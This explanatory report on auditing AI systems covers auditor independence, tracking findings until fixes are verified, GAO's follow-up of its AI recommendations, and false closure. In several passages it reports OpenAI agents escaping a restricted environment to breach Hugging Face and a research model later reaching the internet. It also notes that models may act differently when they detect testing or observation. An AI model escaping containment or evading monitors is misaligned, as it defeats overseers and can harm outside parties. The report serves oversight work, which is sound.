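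The case for making developers pay is that they create the risk and collect the revenue. Taxpayers who never use a model shouldn't have to fund its inspection. Developers' payments can also grow with the number and power of their models, while public budgets depend on politics.

The objection is that auditors then depend on the companies they audit. Suppose an audit firm has four clients, all frontier developers, and each pays $5 million a year. If a harsh report drives one away, the firm loses a quarter of its income. Even honest managers may give the developer the benefit of the doubt on a close question, or decide not to ask for another week of access. Altman and Amodei have both promoted outside evaluators, but the Associated Press notes that their companies can limit the evaluators' access and dispense with their evaluations.

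A levy would deal with much of this. Each developer would pay the same $5 million to a public regulator, which would choose the auditor and hire it for, say, three years. The developer could complain about poor work but couldn't dismiss the auditor or reduce its fee. The auditor would then have to please the regulator, which wants problems found, instead of the developer. The industry-wide pool that Miles Brundage suggested could work similarly, but it would need managers the companies didn't control.

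Legislators could also use registries and licensing to help keep auditors independent. California's registry under AB 1405 will set independence standards, and a state can use a registry to see which developers each auditor works for. Licensing, as in the draft federal bill, would go further if the US centre could revoke the licence of an auditor that was too lenient with its clients. Neither measure removes the auditor's financial tie to the developer, so both work best alongside a rule that a developer must give public reasons for replacing its auditor.

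Government assessors avoid commercial pressure. Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, told the Bloomberg columnist that AISI would be a good candidate to evaluate developers, as one of a diverse range of evaluators. Burnham has offered AISI's expertise for that purpose. But public money does not guarantee independence either. The US centre's $10 million budget includes no fees from developers, yet the administration could still stop it from publishing and reportedly bring it closer to the White House. An auditor needs protection from anyone who can dismiss it or suppress its report, whether a company or a president.

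LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to 'let rip' with AI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million to a new British biosecurity laboratory, alongside £100 million from the government. The laboratory will help develop medical defences against new pathogens, so its staff will not normally have to judge their donors' models. If ministers later asked it to assess whether those models help people make pathogens, two companies providing up to two-thirds of its money would have an interest in the result. A compulsory levy would be safer than a donation for that work, because a company could not withdraw it after an unwelcome finding.

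## Tracking a finding and proving it is fixed

After an organisation pays for a fix, someone has to check that the engineers did the work and that it solved the problem. Outsiders often see only that a finding is "closed", so they depend on what the organisation wrote down beforehand.

### A usable tracking record

Each finding needs only one row in a spreadsheet if it has the right columns. The benefits agency could fill in its row as follows, assuming the budget office agrees to take $1.2 million from the call-centre project.

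| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | The claim-screening model wrongly flags about 8 percent of applicants over seventy as likely frauds, against 2 percent of younger applicants (reported 1 December 2026) |
| Owner | The executive in charge of the claims programme |
| Budget holder | The claims executive for $600,000; the agency's budget director for $1.2 million |
| Cost | $1.8 million, plus $75,000 a month for manual checks |
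| Funding source | The programme's own budget in January; the call-centre project in March |
| Interim decision | Staff check claims from applicants over seventy by hand; the deputy head's permission to run the model lapses on 31 March |
| Due date | 31 October 2027 for the rebuild; 31 January 2028 for closure |
| Evidence needed for closure | The model wrongly flags no more than 3 percent of older applicants, both in a test on 2,000 claims and in three months of supervised use |
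| Who confirms it | An analyst in the Chief AI Officer's office who did not work on the rebuild |

Listing the owner and the budget holder in separate fields lets a reader see why a fix is late. If the contractor has not started by May, either the budget director never released the money or the claims executive never signed the contract, and the agency can press the right person. When a due date moves, the agency should keep the old date next to the new one and add the reason, so that a finding that has missed four deadlines doesn't look the same as one that is on time.

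The agency should decide what evidence will close the finding before the contractor starts, while nobody has a result to defend. The test also has to be large enough to show whether the model meets the agency's limit of 3 percent. Suppose the agency tries the rebuilt model on 100 past claims that staff have confirmed as honest, and the model wrongly flags two. With so few claims, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 6 percent, which is not much better than the original 8. If the model wrongly flags 40 out of 2,000, also 2 percent, the true rate is unlikely to be above 2.6 percent, and the agency can be fairly confident that the model meets the limit.

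Organisations may have to build this record themselves. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, catalogued 390 tools for auditing AI and interviewed 35 people who build or use them. Many of the tools help auditors evaluate a system, but far fewer help them communicate the results or press for changes. The catalogue stops in September 2023, so there may be more of these tools now.

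### Why someone else should confirm the fix

The claims executive shouldn't close the finding alone, because an open finding counts against the executive and the manual checks take up the programme's staff time. The budget director also benefits from closure, since it ends requests for more money. These incentives matter even if both people are honest, because most people who have spent ten months on a repair are inclined to believe it succeeded.

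Federal technology projects provide some evidence of how people rate their own work. Agencies' chief information officers publish a risk rating for each major project on a public website, the Federal IT Dashboard. In October 2026, GAO compared 53 of these ratings with its own assessments, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Better IT Dashboard Investment Risk Ratings*. The two matched in 27 cases. GAO saw more risk than the agency in 24 cases and less risk in two. Carelessness alone should have produced a more even split. Some of the gap may come from old ratings, since agencies had not updated 21 of the 53 on time. The Commerce Department and the Pentagon also disagreed with GAO's recommendations. Even so, the imbalance is large enough to justify a second opinion on agencies' own ratings.

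The finder is often the best person to confirm the fix because they know how to reproduce the fault. A finder who helped design the repair is less suitable because they would be judging their own work. The owner should collect the evidence, and the confirmer should rerun at least part of the test instead of just reading about it. For minor findings, rechecking one closure in ten may be enough. In an agency that follows Circular A-50, the audit follow-up official could keep the register and refuse any closure that doesn't name a confirmer.

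Rechecking also shows whether a fault was fixed when the agency never replies. Between September 2025 and February 2026, GAO's auditors wrote to 23 agencies as ordinary members of the public, reporting faults that made websites or other technology hard for disabled people to use. FedScoop's *Agencies left website accessibility problems unfixed after GAO flagged them* reports that by May, 14 agencies had fixed the fault and nine had not, while 19 had never replied. So at least ten agencies fixed the fault without telling the person who had reported it. Counting replies would have badly underestimated the number of repairs, and only rechecking could show which nine agencies had not made them.

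### How GAO follows up

GAO runs the best-known tracking system for audits of the US government. After the audited agency sends its written response, which is due within 180 days, GAO's staff follow up, usually at least once a year. They ask for documents that show what the agency has done, and post a status and a short explanation on the audit's public page.

A recommendation stays "open" while the agency is planning the work or has finished only part of it. GAO marks it "closed – implemented" once the agency's action satisfies the recommendation's intent. GAO marks it "closed – not implemented" if the agency never followed it and GAO no longer expects it to, for instance because the programme has ended. An AI developer's register should have an equivalent of this last status. If the only choices are "open" and "closed", a finding that the company chose not to fix will look the same as one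 that it fixed.

GAO also writes to the heads of major agencies about the open recommendations it considers most important. The letters alert someone who can fund a fix to a neglected problem, but that person may still choose not to act. Legis1 reports that by August 2026 NASA had gone a year without progress on four priority recommendations, including ones on cybersecurity and the costs of its Artemis moon programme. NASA had 46 open GAO recommendations in total.

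By January 2026, agencies across the government had implemented 77 percent of the recommendations GAO made five years earlier, according to Legis1. Those recommendations date from around 2020, before almost all of GAO's work on AI. The figure is easily confused with another 77 percent in GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan*, which covers proposals since 2011 for removing duplication and saving money. Congress and agencies had fully or partly addressed 1,662 of those 2,148 proposals by March 2026. Excluding the 124 that were only partly addressed, the rate is 72 percent.

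An implementation rate also counts a corrected form the same as a rebuilt payment system. GAO partly makes up for this by reporting the results of its work separately. For fiscal 2026, it counted $62.5 billion in financial benefits and 1,296 improvements to programmes and operations.

### The 35 AI recommendations

GAO's 35 AI recommendations from December 2023 are the largest such set with a public status for each item. GAO's page lists four as implemented, 31 as open, and none as closed without action.

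| What GAO asked for | Made | Implemented | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and accurate inventories of AI uses | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Plans to bring AI uses into line with a 2020 executive order, or retire them | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Government-wide guidance, lists and workforce measures | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Plans for regulating AI in the agency's field | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Four out of 35 is 11 percent, but comparing this with the government-wide 77 percent would be unfair because the recommendations are too new. They were 19 months old when GAO repeated the count of four in July 2025, and they won't be five years old until December 2028.

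For 15 of the 31 open recommendations, the agency had given GAO an expected completion date, none later than about the end of January 2025. The Agriculture Department, for example, expected to complete both of its recommendations by 1 December 2024. By July 2025, GAO had not counted any of the 15 as implemented. The newest agency update on the recommendations page is from August 2024, so the page gives no reason for the missed dates.

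The reasons in the other 16 entries vary. GAO had received no update on five, including one for the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which had disagreed with the recommendation. OMB and the Office of Personnel Management had each completed part of what GAO wanted. Four plans, at the Education, State and Treasury departments, depended on new White House rules. Treasury said its inventory would follow "once OMBs final guidance on use case reporting is published". The administration rescinded or replaced the main rules behind these plans within a year.

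In the remaining five cases, the agency reported taking action, but GAO could not accept the work as complete. Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs each supplied an inventory with information missing, and the Transportation Department supplied one based on an earlier year's instructions. The Environmental Protection Agency said it had put its governance plan into effect and updated its inventory, but sent GAO neither the documentation nor the inventory. GAO might have closed nine recommendations instead of four if it had taken these agencies at their word.

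None of the 31 open entries mentions a shortage of money or staff. That is only weak evidence that resources didn't matter, because the entries are short summaries by GAO, and an agency that has agreed to act may prefer to describe its plans rather than its budget. GAO's page also has no field for cost or funding. With one, Congress could tell whether Agriculture missed its date because nobody had paid for the work or because nobody had got round to it.

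### Veterans Affairs

At the Department of Veterans Affairs, an AI finding became one item in a much longer list. In September 2025, GAO testified to a House subcommittee that the department had not fully implemented 26 recommendations on managing technology, including ones on health records, financial systems, software licences, cloud computing and the cybersecurity workforce (Harris, 2025, *Veterans Affairs*). The department had also not implemented a 27th recommendation, to correct its AI inventory.

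The department had published an inventory, planned for updates and appointed a responsible official, but some of the inventory's required information was missing or wrong. The inventory grew from 40 AI uses in 2023 to 229 in 2024. A department that postpones this kind of correction for a year may have almost six times as many entries to correct.

Tight budgets could plausibly have contributed, given the department's trouble finding money and technical resources for AI. For fiscal 2026, the department requested about $7.3 billion for technology, about 4 percent less than the year before, and planned to cut the equivalent of 931 full-time technology staff. But Harris does not link either figure to the inventory, and filling in missing fields costs far less than replacing a health records system.

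The department's later behaviour suggests that priority mattered at least as much. It filled in the safeguard entries for its deployed high-impact AI by the April 2026 deadline. It could have lost the use of those systems if it had missed that deadline, but it faced no such penalty for ignoring GAO's recommendation. The new entries may have met much of the recommendation, but only a new check by GAO could establish that.

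### Whether cheap recommendations close sooner

Agencies seem likely to deal with inexpensive recommendations first. The four in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) should cost very little. Each asks an agency to change its policy on recording lessons from AI purchases, which doesn't require a new system or a contractor. All four agencies agreed.

Nextgov's *Agencies are missing a step to share information on better AI acquisition* reports that OMB had told agencies to align their AI purchasing policies with its guidance by 29 December 2025. GAO's report, published in April 2026, still found no requirement to collect lessons at any of the four agencies, although they could have added one at almost no cost.

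The 35 older recommendations can't show whether cost predicts delay, because nearly all of them ask for documents, so there are no expensive ones to compare them with. They do show that a low cost doesn't guarantee a quick fix, since 31 inexpensive ones were still open after 19 months. Each of the four that closed needed only one document from a single office, and the Office of Personnel Management closed two of them with the same memorandum. An accurate inventory, by contrast, needs answers from every office that uses AI, every year. Four cases are too few to prove anything, but they suggest that the number of people who have to cooperate may predict delay better than cost does.

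If that is right, the new purchasing recommendations should close fairly soon, because one senior official can sign a revised policy. Getting hundreds of purchasing officers to write down what went wrong will take longer.

### How a developer shows that a fix works

AI developers have no equivalent of GAO's public list. A developer that wants outsiders to believe a problem is fixed can retest the system, let an outside assessor check the result, and publish what it changed.

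A retest should start with the original failure, then cover similar cases that the engineers have not seen. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) separates fixed tests for known risks from monitoring and from adversarial audits, in which testers look for new ways to make a model misbehave. Fixed tests are useful for catching an old fault that returns in a new model. They are less useful for finding faults that nobody has thought of, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

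Outside assessors helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, but investigating a failure does not verify that it has been fixed. OpenAI (2026) said in July that METR and Redwood Research were assessing how its models had behaved, that the security company CrowdStrike was helping to validate its account of events, and that the board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review. When METR and Redwood reported on their separate review in October, they had not verified OpenAI's patches.

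Outside assessments at OpenAI last weeks or a few months, so an assessor may leave before engineers finish a fix, which makes the fix harder to verify. A contract could provide for a return visit of a few days, with access to the same tests, once the company says the work is complete.

Publication lets others compare the company's claims with later events. A useful notice would describe the fault in general terms, the change and its date, the result of the retest, and any work still outstanding. Developers can leave out details that would help an attacker. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, goes further and argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full "safety cases", which are evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation,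 as an aspiration for now. If such a document had to list every open finding, a developer could not start the next run without disclosing an unfinished repair.

#### OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face incident

In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had run its expanded monitoring system on the recorded behaviour of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. In this retest, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped from their restricted environment, Business Today reports. In the real incident, the agents did not breach Hugging Face until more than 30 hours after that point.

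OpenAI had not been running its monitors on the tests in which the incident began. The replay shows that the new system can recognise that behaviour early, which is good evidence, but only on a narrow question. A developer that couldn't detect even a failure it had already studied could not justify closing the finding.

But OpenAI carried out the reconstruction itself and has published no independent validation of it. Its engineers also knew what the agents had done when they improved the system, so the replay may overstate how well it would catch behavior they hadn't seen. Live agents might change their plans if they suspected that someone was watching, which recorded agents can't do. The reported result also omits the number of false alarms during ordinary work, which affects how seriously staff take a real one.

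The largest gap is what people would have done after the warning. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, OpenAI believes the warning "would have given our responders time to interrupt the activity". Thirty hours is plenty of time if someone acts. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs before the breach, including an alert from a cybersecurity tool on 27 June. A replay can show that the alarm would have sounded, but testing the response requires an unannounced drill with the staff on duty that night.

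A real incident in September provided better evidence because nobody had scripted the failure. When a research model gained limited access to the internet, the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Because the model still reached the internet, the incident supports closing a finding about slow detection but not one about weak containment.

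### False closure

A finding is falsely closed when the register lists it as finished but the shortfall remains. This can happen without deception, because each of the usual causes produces a document that looks like proof.

An organisation may write a policy and then fail to follow it. For example, agencies missed deadlines in their own procedures when rating 21 of the 53 projects GAO examined on the Federal IT Dashboard, including all nine at the Department of Health and Human Services. GAO's purchasing recommendations carry the same risk. If they are read literally, an agency could satisfy them by adopting a requirement, before any official had recorded a lesson.

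An outsider can detect this by asking for the records the policy should have produced. A department that says it collects lessons from AI purchases should be able to supply the last five, with dates. It is a bad sign if a new policy has no records after six months, or if the records are all dated the day of the auditor's request.

A fix that passes only the original test is harder to spot. The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety* quotes OpenAI as saying in August 2026 that it had "further hardened and red-teamed" its research environments after the breach. In September a model reached the internet through a different weakness. The August work may have fixed everything it was meant to fix, but if OpenAI had marked as fixed a finding that its models could reach the internet from restricted environments, that status would have been wrong within weeks.

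The benefits agency could make the same mistake by feeding its model thousands of extra claims from applicants over seventy. The model might pass the closure test while wrongly flagging people in their sixties, or people whose children fill in the forms for them. Readers of a closure report should check whether the test included cases the repair team had not seen, and who picked them. They can also check later incidents for the same harm recorded under a different name. If three findings in two years all describe agents leaving a restricted environment, the company has probably been blocking escape routes one at a time.

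Replacing a faulty system gives its owner an especially tempting reason to close a finding, because the system is gone. For example, OMB plans to retire the Federal IT Dashboard and move agencies to a new reporting system. An agency could argue that the move makes GAO's criticism of its ratings irrelevant, but the same officials would supply the ratings to the new system, and the ratings would be no more accurate unless agencies changed how they produce them.

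One of the four AI recommendations that GAO counts as implemented has a related problem, because the executive order that justified closing it is no longer in force. GAO had asked OMB to publish a roadmap for its guidance on AI. OMB replied that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had made this unnecessary, and in July 2024 GAO agreed that the order fully met the recommendation. President Trump rescinded the order six months later. GAO's decision was correct at the time, and OMB has since issued new AI guidance. A tracking record could name the law, order or system that a closure depends on, so that the finding can be reopened if that changes.

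AI developers replace their models every few months. A company can close a finding about one model by saying that customers now use the next one, even though it trained both in the same environment and with the same safeguards. The warning signs are a closure date close to a release date, a reason such as "superseded", and published tests of the new model that leave out the one its predecessor failed. The finding should carry over to the new model and stay open until that model passes the old test. Retiring a system resolves a finding only when nothing replaces it, as when an agency stops scoring people altogether instead of buying a different scoring tool.
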